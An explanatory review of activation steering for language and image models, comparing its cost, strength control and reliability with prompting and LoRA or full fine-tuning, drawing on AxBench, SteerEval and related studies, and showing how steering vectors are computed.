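# Activation steering of language and image generators compared with prompting and fine-tuning: cost, strength control and reliability

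## What activation steering changes, and how prompting and fine-tuning differ from it

Activation steering controls a generative model, a program that produces text or images, by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. Each layer of a neural network takes in a vector (a list) of these numbers, computes another and passes it on. Steering leaves the user's request unchanged, along with the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers it learned in training. Someone who wants a chatbot to sound more cheerful, or an image generator to work in watercolour, can also reword the request (prompting) or train the model further (fine-tuning). *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) treats all three as forms of adaptation that differ in where they act, with prompting acting on the input, fine-tuning on the weights and steering on the activations.

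### From a request to a sentence

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) uses the unfinished sentence "I hate you because" as an example. The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. That vector starts the token's residual stream, the running vector that every later layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

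A typical layer adds to each token's stream twice. First, its attention heads add information from the streams of earlier tokens, so the stream at "because" comes to carry something about "hate". Then a small feed-forward network processes each token's stream separately and adds the result. Every stream in a given model has the same fixed length, which is 768 numbers in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and tens of thousands in some large models. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, which is largely why a vector added from outside can have an effect many layers later.

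After the last layer the model takes the final vector h at the last token and compares it with a stored vector u(y) for every token y in its vocabulary:

P(y | text) ∝ exp(h · u(y))

The dot product h · u(y) is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. Exponentiating and normalizing these scores gives the next-token distribution. The program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A 200-token answer therefore takes 200 passes, and an intervention can act in every one.

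A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to do what the user asks. For example, OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), has the same architecture as GPT-3 and differs only in its extra training on human data. Any comparison between prompting and steering depends on which kind of model is used, because a prompt that gives an order relies on instruction training, which a base model lacks.

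### From a request to a picture

In a text-to-image diffusion model, a text encoder, often a transformer, turns a request such as "a dog on a beach" into a set of vectors. The picture begins as a grid of random noise. A second network, the denoiser, uses the text vectors to estimate the noise in the grid. The program subtracts part of the estimated noise and feeds the cleaner grid back into the denoiser. Dozens of these steps turn the noise into a picture. Many generators run the steps on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

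Running a large network dozens of times to make one picture is slow, so developers have trained few-step generators that need only one to four steps. The number of steps also affects steering, because the denoiser has activations at every layer and image position in each step. An intervention acts once in a one-step generator but can act fifty times in a fifty-step generator, each time on a partly denoised image that its earlier effects have already changed. A strength that suits one generator may therefore be much too strong or too weak for the other. Much of the experimental evidence on steering images comes from few-step generators and may not apply to slower ones.

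### Where each method acts

A prompt changes the input tokens. This changes every downstream activation, but the user can't directly control how.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, and with them the response to every later request. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them by gradient descent, which means measuring how wrong the model's output is on an example and nudging each weight in the direction that reduces the error. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the common cheap form. It leaves each original weight matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. For an input a, the layer now computes

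Wa + BAa

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If the inner dimension of B and A is 8, as in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), they hold 65,536 numbers in total, 256 times fewer than W. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reports that on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the method cut trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory requirement by a factor of three, without slowing the model when it runs.

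Steering leaves both the tokens and the weights as they are. In its basic form it replaces an activation vector with a shifted one:

h → h + αv

Here h is the activation vector at a chosen layer and token, usually taken from the residual stream, whereas in the earlier formula it was only the final vector. The steering vector v has the same length as h and ideally points in a direction that corresponds to the concept the user wants more of. The strength α is a single number. Zero leaves the model unchanged, larger positive values steer it more strongly, and negative values steer it in the opposite direction. The arrow means that the model replaces the old h with the new one and continues computing from there.

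The formula does not specify where to apply it. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) adds the vector to the residual stream of one layer, at every token after the user's prompt. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) instead adds vectors inside a small set of attention heads. It multiplies each direction by the standard deviation of the activations along it, so its α is measured in standard deviations. The same α may therefore not be comparable between the two papers.

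| Method | What changes | What the user needs | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Input tokens | Access to the input | Remove the wording |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | The weights, training data, gradient computation | Reload a saved copy |
| LoRA | Small matrices added to the weights | The same, with less memory | Take the matrices out again |
| Steering | Activations during a run | Access to activations, and a vector | Stop adding the vector |

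The methods in the last two rows are similar. Adding the same v at every token of every request amounts to adding a constant to one layer of the network, which fine-tuning could also have done. Turner and colleagues compare steering vectors to "virtual bias terms". In practice, the methods differ mainly in that a steering vector stays outside the model, where the user can rescale it or drop it from one request to the next.

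### Why a direction might stand for a concept

Activation steering depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept such as "French" or "female" corresponds to a direction in a network's activations. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish at least three claims within it. The geometric claim is that, for example, the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". The measurement claim is that a concept can be measured from the activations with a simple linear formula. Steering relies on the intervention claim, that adding a suitable vector should change one concept and leave the others as they were.

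The formula for the next-token distribution shows how the claims could hang together. Take the logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king":

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king))

Adding αv to h adds αv · (u(queen) − u(king)) to the right-hand side. If the differences queen − king, woman − man and so on all point the same way, a single v raises the odds of the feminine word in every pair, in proportion to α. If v is also at right angles to the difference between "roi" and "king", the odds of French against English do not change. Park and colleagues prove a general version of this for concepts that can vary independently of each other, and find such directions for a variety of concepts in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

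*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves, within a simplified mathematical model of text, that learning to predict the next token is enough to make a language model represent concepts linearly, whatever its architecture.

The argument applies to the last layer, where the only remaining step is the comparison with u(y), but practitioners mostly steer in the middle of the network because it works better there. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, found the largest effect around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, which has 32 layers. The proof does not cover the many nonlinear computations between that point and the output. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

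Their survey also shows that the hypothesis is false in its strong form, in which every feature is a direction. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday then point in different directions, so no single vector can mean "one day later". For some relations, such as that between a company and its chief executive, researchers looked for a linear representation and found none. The weak form, in which some features are directions, survives mainly because it cannot be refuted, since any counterexample can count as one of the other features. Lee and colleagues want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that this is a family of hypotheses rather than a single one.

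Steering therefore rests on an assumption, as an earlier survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), acknowledges. Ostermann and colleagues reply that steering doesn't need the full hypothesis to hold, as long as the structure is roughly linear and stable enough for an added vector to have a predictable effect. That seems right, but this condition then has to be tested for each concept and model. Showing that a concept is readable doesn't help much. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) warn that a direction that detects a concept well may control it poorly, since a network can carry information that its later layers hardly use.

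### Where the idea came from

Researchers were editing models' internal vectors before large language models existed. By 2016, according to Turner and colleagues, they were making generated faces smile by shifting activations along a "smile" direction. The term "steering vector" comes from *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* by Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), and its meaning was originally narrower. They tested whether adding one vector to the activations of an unmodified GPT-2 with 117 million parameters could make it produce a given sentence word for word. They used gradient descent to find a vector for each sentence. Vectors added at layer 6 or 7 of 12 recovered their sentences almost perfectly, scoring above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. In the same tests, vectors added at the input scored 34, and those added just before the output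 scored below 7.

In the same paper, Subramani and colleagues extended the method from sentences to concepts. They averaged the vectors of 100 positive restaurant reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and used the difference to turn negative reviews into positive ones and vice versa. In *Harnessing the Latent Space*, Subramani (2026) traces the approach to his 2019 work on LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced, and notes that "steering vector" now commonly refers to a concept rather than a sentence.

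In 2023 several groups developed methods that don't require searching for a separate vector for each sentence. Activation addition, the method of Turner and colleagues, runs the model on two short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" and subtracts one set of activations from the other. With the resulting vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Li and colleagues independently developed inference-time intervention to make models answer more truthfully. Zou and colleagues named the wider programme of reading and controlling internal representations "representation engineering". Contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues posted in December 2023 and published in 2024, uses hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one, to average out whatever is peculiar to any single pair.

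### What steering requires and what it offers

Steering requires the ability to read and overwrite a model's activations while it runs. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are free to download. Customers who use a model only through a chat window or a text interface cannot steer it unless the provider builds in the option. The developer of a closed model can steer it directly. Lee and colleagues cite work at Anthropic that turned Claude 3 Sonnet's output towards the Golden Gate Bridge by amplifying one internal feature. Most published tests use open models of up to about 14 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about much larger ones.

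Activation steering is reversible, leaves the model's weights unchanged and lets the user adjust its strength. Each of these benefits is useful but more limited than it seems. Removing the steering vector restores the original model at once, but text the model wrote under steering stays in the conversation and continues to influence what follows. Steering can also have side effects even though the weights are unchanged. Ostermann and colleagues note that models often store several concepts in overlapping directions, so steering one concept can shift others, and that steering may interfere with behaviour a model learned in safety training.

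The strength setting is the least dependable of the three. When Subramani and colleagues steered the sentence "the taste is excellent!" towards negative sentiment, it did not change at strengths of 0.5 and 1. At 1.5 the output repeated "bitter taste", and at 2 it became "the taste is unpleasant". Panickssery and colleagues had to restrict their range of strengths because large values made the text worse. Reversing the sign of the vector does not always reverse its effect. In their multiple-choice test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered it to 0.56, as intended, but adding the vector also lowered it, to 0.60.

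Ostermann and colleagues rate steering highly on specificity and reversibility, but they base these ratings on results from earlier papers and call the ratings "indicative rather than definitive". They observe that most of those papers compare one steering method with another or with a prompt, and that few compare steering with fine-tuning.

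## Deciding whether to prompt, fine-tune or steer a language model

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) tested prompting, fine-tuning and a range of steering methods on the same concepts with the same judge, and prompting performed best. It has become the usual starting point for later work. Prompting is still a good default, but newer steering methods have narrowed or closed the gap, and prompting seems to do less well when the aim is to keep something out of the text.

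### How AxBench works

AxBench starts from short descriptions of concepts, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment". Wu and colleagues took these from a public catalogue of directions found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks that learn, without labelled examples, to split activations into many directions, each rarely active. They sampled 500 concepts for each of the four layers where they intervened, which were layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Both are instruction-tuned Google models, with about 2 and 9 billion parameters.

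Each concept has 144 training examples. In half, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, answers an ordinary instruction and works the concept into its answer. The other half are Gemma's answers to other instructions, with no concept added. Fine-tuning uses only the first half. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini uses the concept's description, not the examples, to write a prompt telling Gemma to bring in the concept even where it seems out of place.

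The test uses ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a public set of everyday requests. Gemma replies to each in up to 128 tokens, and under steering it does so at each of 14 strengths. For each concept, Wu and colleagues pick the strength that scores best on five of the instructions and report its score on the other five, so no method is scored on the inputs used to tune it. Prompting and fine-tuning have no strength setting in this test.

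GPT-4o-mini then gives each answer three marks of 0, 1 or 2: one for how well the concept appears (c), one for whether the answer is on the topic of the instruction (i), and one for fluency (f). The AxBench score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Marks of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any mark is zero, the score is zero, so an answer with marks of 2, 2 and 0 scores zero even though its ordinary average is 1.33. This stops a method from scoring well by repeating the concept in broken English, or by writing an excellent answer that ignores the concept.

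In one of the paper's examples, Gemma-2-9B had to explain natural selection while expressing "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". The prompted model produced a cheerful, correct explanation with marks of 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 1.5. With a steering method called ReFT-r1 at a strength of 1.0, the answer opened with a meadow at sunset and got marks of 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. The useful range of strengths was narrow in this case. At 0.2 the concept did not come through, so the score was zero, and at 1.2 the model wrote fluently about picnics and friendship but left out natural selection.

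### What AxBench found

| Method | How it works | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction before the request | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | A small trained edit to activations | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Small trained matrices added to the weights | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained by gradient descent | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
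| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus average without | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE | The direction whose label matches the concept | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

Each model's scores are averages over its two layers, and none is close to the maximum of 2. Because a single zero makes an answer's whole score zero, a low average may combine a few high scores with many zeros. For example, a method that scores 1.5 on about one answer in six and zero on the rest averages about 0.24.

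Prompting and LoReFT score about the same on the 2-billion-parameter model, but prompting gains the most from a larger model. With 9 billion parameters, its score is 50% higher, LoReFT's is 8% higher, and those of LoRA and ReFT-r1 are slightly lower. This is plausibly because larger models follow prompts better, which doesn't help steering with a vector much. However, two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

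The ranking also depends on what counts as steering. Wu and colleagues group LoReFT with the fine-tuning methods, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged and edits activations while the model runs. Ostermann and colleagues classify its family of methods as steering. By their definition, LoReFT, the runner-up in AxBench, is the best steering method, and the gap between it and prompting is 0.15 rather than 0.35.

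Several features of the design probably hurt the simplest vectors. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, so the difference between their averages may reflect differences in the two models' writing as well as the concept. Wu and colleagues used layers that had ready-made SAEs, rather than the layers that steer best. They also chose the training settings for ReFT-r1 by how well it detected concepts, which is a poor guide to control. Difference in means, for example, had the highest average detection score of any method (0.942, where 1 is perfect) but was far behind prompting at producing concepts.

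The scores are therefore best read as the state of the field in early 2025 on one kind of task. Researchers developing later methods tried to beat them. For instance, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained interventions to imitate the effect of a prompt, and report in *Steer Like the LLM* that these compare favourably with prompting on AxBench.

### Putting a concept in and keeping it out

AxBench measures only how well a method adds a concept. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) also tested how well methods remove one. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 (0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and SmolLM3 (3 billion).

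To test concept injection, Macocco and colleagues used 60 everyday concepts, such as carrot, kidney and golf, with 400 training sentences for each. They gave the models vague requests like "Tell a story" and collected 1,000 continuations for every combination of concept, method and model. The prompts were simple ("You are a chatbot that specializes in X"), and fine-tuning used a small LoRA. The steering methods were contrastive activation addition, inference-time intervention and Linear-AcT, which changes activations with a linear map instead of adding a fixed vector. A larger model, OLMo2-32B, scored the continuations much as AxBench does, but they kept the scores separate, so readers can see which other scores fall when a method adds the concept.

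Prompting and LoRA were better than steering at injecting a concept, scoring higher on both concept and fluency. Steering could get the concept into a base model's text, but often by repetition. When Linear-AcT was used to inject the concept "carrot", SmolLM3 repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Of the three steering methods, contrastive activation addition best balanced concept and fluency. In larger Qwen3 models, prompting worked better and steering worked less well, which fits the AxBench pattern.

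The order reversed for concept removal, where the task was to stop models from producing toxic text in response to prompts designed to provoke it. All three steering methods removed more toxicity than prompting or LoRA, often by a wide margin. Macocco and colleagues fitted the steering methods on 356 highly toxic sentences and 379 harmless ones. They fine-tuned with LoRA on 455 examples in which a toxic opening has a harmless continuation, and they tried ten prompts asking for polite or harmless text.

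This may be because a user's prompt can counteract a prompt asking for harmless text, whereas a vector acts on the model regardless of what the user types. In the blog post *On representation steering*, Wu (2025), AxBench's lead author, recommends always starting with a prompting baseline. But he notes that users can override or dilute a prompt that tells a model to avoid something, and that a trained steering method can hold up better against such attacks.

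The removal result is less certain than the injection result because it comes from only one kind of content, and Macocco and colleagues say that more elaborate prompts might do better. Any text that isn't toxic also scores well on removal, even if it is dull, evasive or incoherent. Their main comparison gives fluency scores only for injection, and the judge often returned no score for instruction following on the toxic prompts. Steering is worth trying whenever the goal is removal, but these scores don't measure how usable the detoxified answers were.

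### Whether instruction tuning blocks steering

The same paper also claims that steering barely works on instruction-tuned models. Under all three steering methods, these models mentioned the target concept hardly more often than they did without steering. For example, when the prompt was "Imagine a world" and the target concept was carrots, they described an imaginary world well but didn't mention carrots. Steering still helped somewhat with toxicity. If the claim held generally, it would rule out most practical uses of steering, since nearly every chatbot is instruction-tuned.

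It can't hold in every case, because steering had an effect on the models in AxBench, both of which are instruction-tuned. An unmodified Gemma would be unlikely to mention rental equipment and would presumably score near zero, but ReFT-r1 averaged 0.543 on those models. Even difference in means had some effect.

Two other studies provide a closer test because they steer instruction-tuned models with difference-in-means vectors and tune the steering strength. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) tried to make seven models explain things by analogy. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerEval, a benchmark covering personality, sentiment and features of language.

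| Study | Instruction-tuned models | Where it intervenes | Strength | Effect of difference vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | Residual stream, one layer | Best of 14 per concept | Weak |
| Macocco and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B; SmolLM3, 3B | Attention outputs, all layers | No sweep reported | Almost none for injection |
| Xu | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, 2B to 32B | Residual stream, best layer | Swept up to α = 2 | Positive in all seven models |
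| Xu and colleagues | Gemma-2 9B, Qwen-2.5 7B, Llama-3.1 8B | Intermediate activations | Searched on validation data | Strong for broad concepts, almost none for exact wording |

In all seven models Xu tested, asking for an analogy in the prompt worked better than steering with the analogy vector. Xu scored answers from 1 to 5 on the quality of the analogy, fluency and relevance, and combined the three scores with a harmonic mean. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the vector raised the combined score from 3.22 to 3.94, while prompting reached 4.54. Random vectors of the same length left the score at about 3.22, so the gain depended on the vector's direction. Gains from steering ranged from 0.15 for Llama to 0.81 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen.

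Steering vectors did even better on broad concepts in SteerEval, which scores outputs from 0 to 4. Steering Gemma-2-9B towards a personality trait such as autonomy raised its score from 0.58 to 3.10, matching the better of two prompts. For general features of language, such as redundancy, steering scored 2.98 and the best prompt 2.72. But when the target was exact wording, such as including "hooray", the vectors scored 0.14 or less in all three domains, while prompts stayed around 3. Overall, prompting averaged 3.1 and steering 2.0. Xu and colleagues suggest that steering's weakness on narrow targets explains part of prompting's lead on AxBench, where many concepts are narrow.

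So instruction-tuned models can respond strongly to simple vectors. The site of intervention may partly explain why they didn't in the experiments of Macocco and colleagues, who added their vectors to the outputs of the attention heads and applied Linear-AcT at normalization steps. AxBench and Xu intervened directly on the residual stream. Nobody seems to have compared these sites on the same instruction-tuned models with everything else held constant.

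Steering strength seems the more likely cause of the failures. The best setting varies a lot between models. In Xu's tests, the instruction-tuned Gemma models did best at α = 1 and collapsed from 1.5, while the Qwen models were still improving at 2. A single untuned setting can therefore be too strong for one model and too weak for another. In the failed cases, the steered text was mostly indistinguishable from ordinary output and almost perfectly fluent, as it would be if the steering were too weak. Strong steering that failed would more likely have damaged the text. Macocco and colleagues themselves recommend testing a range of settings for the two methods that have them.

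The same method did steer the base models, so instruction tuning must have changed something. But Xu found the opposite pattern. In Gemma-2, the base models hardly responded to the analogy vector at any layer or strength, while their instruction-tuned versions did. The base models of Qwen-2.5, whose developers had mixed instruction data into the original training, were already partly steerable. Three of the four base models that Macocco and colleagues steered belong to the later Qwen3 family, so the two papers may disagree less about base models than they appear to.

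The source of the vectors probably matters too. Xu compared activations on prompts such as "Explain [concept] using an analogy" and "Explain [concept] technically". The resulting vector may partly encode "the user has asked for an analogy", which would mainly affect a model trained to follow requests. The carrot vectors came from sentences about carrots, so they encode a topic but no request. Instruction tuning trains a model to act on requests and stay on topic, which would strengthen the effect of the analogy vector and weaken that of the carrot vector. This is a guess, but it fits both results and would be easy to test by building both kinds of vector for the same concept.

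Work on intermediate stages of training suggests that "instruction tuning" is too broad a label to predict how well a model can be steered. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) tested honesty steering on successive checkpoints of OLMo-3, whose developers released every stage. The base model did not respond. The first round of fine-tuning brought the steering score to 1.8, and later rounds that included safety training cut it to 0.3. In a separate branch trained for reasoning, the score ended at 6.4, higher than at any earlier stage. There is also some evidence that some models may actively resist steering. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie et al., 2026) reports that the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 explicitly corrected itself in 3.8% of cases while off-topic steering was still running.

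Evidence suggests that some steering methods, at some settings, do almost nothing to instruction-tuned models. A vector that works on a base model may need a different layer, strength or set of training examples to work on the chatbot version, so a failed first attempt is weak evidence that the model cannot be steered.

### Criteria beyond a benchmark score

Benchmarks like these measure how well a method achieves its effect, but a user may also care how much data it needs or whether it disturbs everything else the model does. In a paper at the ACL conference in July 2026, Ostermann and colleagues propose eight criteria for comparing forms of adaptation. They give a plus where published work commonly shows the property, a minus where there is a systematic weakness, and a zero where evidence is mixed or missing.

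| Criterion | Meaning | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Difference vectors | Trained steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Stable effect over repeated trials and similar inputs | 0 | + | + | + | + |
| Generalization | Carries over to new tasks and domains | 0 | + | + | 0 | + |
| Specificity | Leaves other behaviour alone | 0 | − | 0 | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | Cheap to set up and run | + | − | + | + | 0 |
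| Data efficiency | Works with few examples | + | − | 0 | + | 0 |
| Composability | Combines with other adaptations | + | − | + | 0 | 0 |
| Usability | Easy to apply and evaluate | + | − | − | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | Easy to undo or adjust | + | − | + | + | + |

"Trained steering" covers methods such as LoReFT and ReFT-r1. The table leaves out steering with SAEs, which needs a lot of compute and data because training an SAE can take billions of recorded activations. Downloading a trained SAE avoids this step.

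The list has no criterion for how strong the effect is. Even a weak effect can be consistent, so difference vectors can get a plus for reliability and prompting a zero, although prompting scored almost four times as high on AxBench. The plus also rests on tests with inputs similar to those that produced the vector. The minus for reversibility is too harsh for full fine-tuning, since restoring a saved copy of the weights undoes the training. The table is more useful for narrowing down the methods than for choosing one.

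Ostermann and colleagues recommend changing the weights when the new behaviour should be global and permanent, prompting for quick and exploratory work, and steering for changes that are local, conditional or temporary.

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) illustrates the first case with an experiment on making a model answer from the text supplied with a question instead of from what it had learned earlier. The unmodified model did this on 46.7% of 137 test items. A prompt raised the rate to 55.5%. Steering raised it to 56.9% at the largest tested strength that passed the paper's checks for side effects. Combining the two gave 60.6%, too small a gain over the prompt alone to rule out chance. Fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers reached 75.9%. A developer who wants this behaviour in every conversation, and has the data, should probably fine-tune.

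### A decision procedure

The following order starts with the checks that need the fewest resources. Most of the evidence comes from small open models, so someone using a much larger model should lean further towards prompting until a test shows that another method works better.

1. Try a prompt, whatever the goal. A strong model can draft it, as in AxBench, and a few examples of the desired output often help. On SteerEval, three examples raised the average score of prompting from 2.9 to 3.2 in Qwen and to 3.3 in Llama, though they made almost no difference in Gemma. With a base model, write an opening for it to continue instead of an order. Running cost is rarely a reason to skip this step: Wu estimates that a 100-token prompt takes up about 2.5% of the memory that a 7-billion-parameter model needs for a 4,096-token context. If the prompt does the job on realistic inputs, stop here.

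2. Check what access the model allows. If the provider does not expose the activations, the remaining options are a better prompt or whatever fine-tuning it offers.

3. Decide whether the task is injection or removal. For injection, LoRA or a trained steering method is the natural next step after a prompt. Difference vectors are worth trying for broad qualities such as tone or personality, but not for exact wording. For removal, test steering alongside the prompt from the beginning, especially if users may try to talk the model out of its instructions, and check that the cleaned-up answers are still useful.

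4. Ask whether the effect needs a dial. If different users or requests call for different amounts of the same quality, steering has a real advantage, because only the strength has to change. LoRA also allows some of this, since the user can scale the added matrices. If a fixed amount is enough, the dial is just one more setting to get wrong.

5. Count the concepts. For one or two that should always be present, the effort of fine-tuning may pay off. For hundreds, a prompt template needs no fitting at all, a difference vector needs a small set of examples for each concept, and a separate LoRA for each becomes a burden to train and store. Fitting costs start to matter here, and so does the option of training a system that predicts the intervention from a description.

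6. Run the remaining candidates against the prompt and the unmodified model on inputs that played no part in the fitting. Tune the layer and strength separately for each model, including the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same one, and look at the concept, relevance and fluency marks separately before combining them. If steering does no better than the prompt and the task needs no dial, keep the prompt.

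## Computing a steering vector from example activations

The simplest way to compute a steering vector is to run the model on texts that have a concept and texts that lack it, then subtract the average activation on the second set from the average on the first. This takes little compute because it needs no gradient descent. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector for Llama 2 Chat in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Choosing the examples is the hard part, because anything else that differs between the two sets of texts also ends up in the vector.

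### The procedure

Suppose that a layer's activations had only two numbers instead of thousands, and that the concept is cheerfulness.

1. Write examples with the concept (positives) and without it (negatives). Two of each will do here, though real vectors usually need dozens or hundreds.

2. Run the unmodified model on each example and record one activation vector at the chosen layer. Say the positives give (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the negatives give (0, 2) and (0, 0).

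3. Compute a direction. The positives average (2, 2) and the negatives (0, 1), so the difference is v = (2, 1).

4. Add αv at the same layer while the model generates text. With α = 0.5, an activation of (1, 1) becomes (1, 1) + (1, 0.5) = (2, 1.5).

Some researchers first scale v to length 1, which here gives about (0.89, 0.45). The direction doesn't change, but the same α now has a smaller effect.

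### Four ways to compute the direction

The example used the difference in means. With n₊ positive activations h⁺ and n₋ negative activations h⁻, the formula is

v = (1/n₊) Σ h⁺ − (1/n₋) Σ h⁻

Contrastive activation addition applies the same idea to matched pairs. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question p, followed once by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour (c⁺) and once by the other letter (c⁻). One question, for instance, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. If a(p, c) is the activation at the answer letter, then

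v = (1/n) Σ [a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻)]

The average of the differences between paired activations equals the difference between the two groups' averages. Pairing (3, 1) with (0, 2) and (1, 3) with (0, 0) gives differences of (3, −1) and (1, 3), which average (2, 1). Subtracting the second group's average, (0, 1), from the first group's, (2, 2), gives the same vector. Pairing therefore changes the result only if it leads the user to write different example texts.

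Inference-time intervention starts with a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. Li and colleagues trained one for each attention head in LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones:

P(true) = sigmoid(θ · x)

Here x is the head's output at the last token of the question and answer, and θ is the direction the probe learns. They ranked the heads by how accurately their probes classified answers held back from training, and steered only the best 48. Each selected head's output becomes

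x → x + ασθ

where σ is the standard deviation of the activations along θ. They also tried replacing the probe's θ with the difference in means.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. With h̄ as their average, it is the vector w of length 1 that maximizes

Σ [w · (h − h̄)]²

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues applied PCA to the positive examples alone. They also tested a version, based on work by Zou and colleagues, that applies PCA to the differences between randomly paired examples. PCA does not determine the sign of w, so the user has to check which way it points.

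The same four activations give three different directions:

| Method | What sets the direction | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | The two averages | (2, 1) |
| Contrastive activation addition | The average difference within pairs | (2, 1) |
| Probe | The boundary with the widest margin between the sets | (1, 1) |
| PCA on the positives | The largest variation among the positives | (1, −1), or its reverse |

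The PCA result shows the risk of ignoring the negatives. The two positives differ from each other along (1, −1), which poorly reflects how they differ from the negatives. On AxBench, PCA scored 0.105 and the paired version 0.127, about half the score of difference in means.

### Why a good detector can steer badly

In AxBench, a probe scored 0.940 at detecting concepts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.098 at steering. Difference in means detected concepts equally well and steered more than twice as well. Detection was also easy in this test, since a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a direction when it writes.

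Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also illustrate a geometric reason with hypothetical data. Suppose a concept shares part of its direction with an unrelated feature, such as sentence length. Variation in length then adds noise to any measurement along the concept's direction. Training tilts the probe away from length to reduce this noise, which improves classification but moves the probe off the concept's direction. Likewise, in the worked example, the probe's direction (1, 1) is at right angles to the variation between the two positives, so both get the same score. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also contrasts difference in means, which depends only on the centres of the two groups, with a probe, which is fitted to classify all the individual activations.

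Marks and Tegmark tested the consequences on Llama 2. They gave the model statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", added a truth direction to the activations at the end of each statement, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for labeling it TRUE rather than FALSE. An effect of 1 means that the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones. With directions learned from statements about cities, the effects in the 13-billion-parameter model were 0.77 for difference in means and 0.13 for the probe, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model the effects were 0.58 and 0.55, and the probe did better at making true statements look false. The probe's disadvantage may therefore shrink in larger models.

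A direction that detects truth poorly can still be effective for steering. One learned from likely and unlikely text that contained no facts was a poor detector of truth overall, but had an effect of 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because the true Spanish statements were also more probable.

Li and colleagues found the same ranking in written answers. They multiplied the share of LLaMA-7B's answers that were truthful by the share that were informative. This score was 30.5% without steering, 34.8% with the probe's direction and 42.3% with difference in means, each at its best strength. A random direction gave 31.2%.

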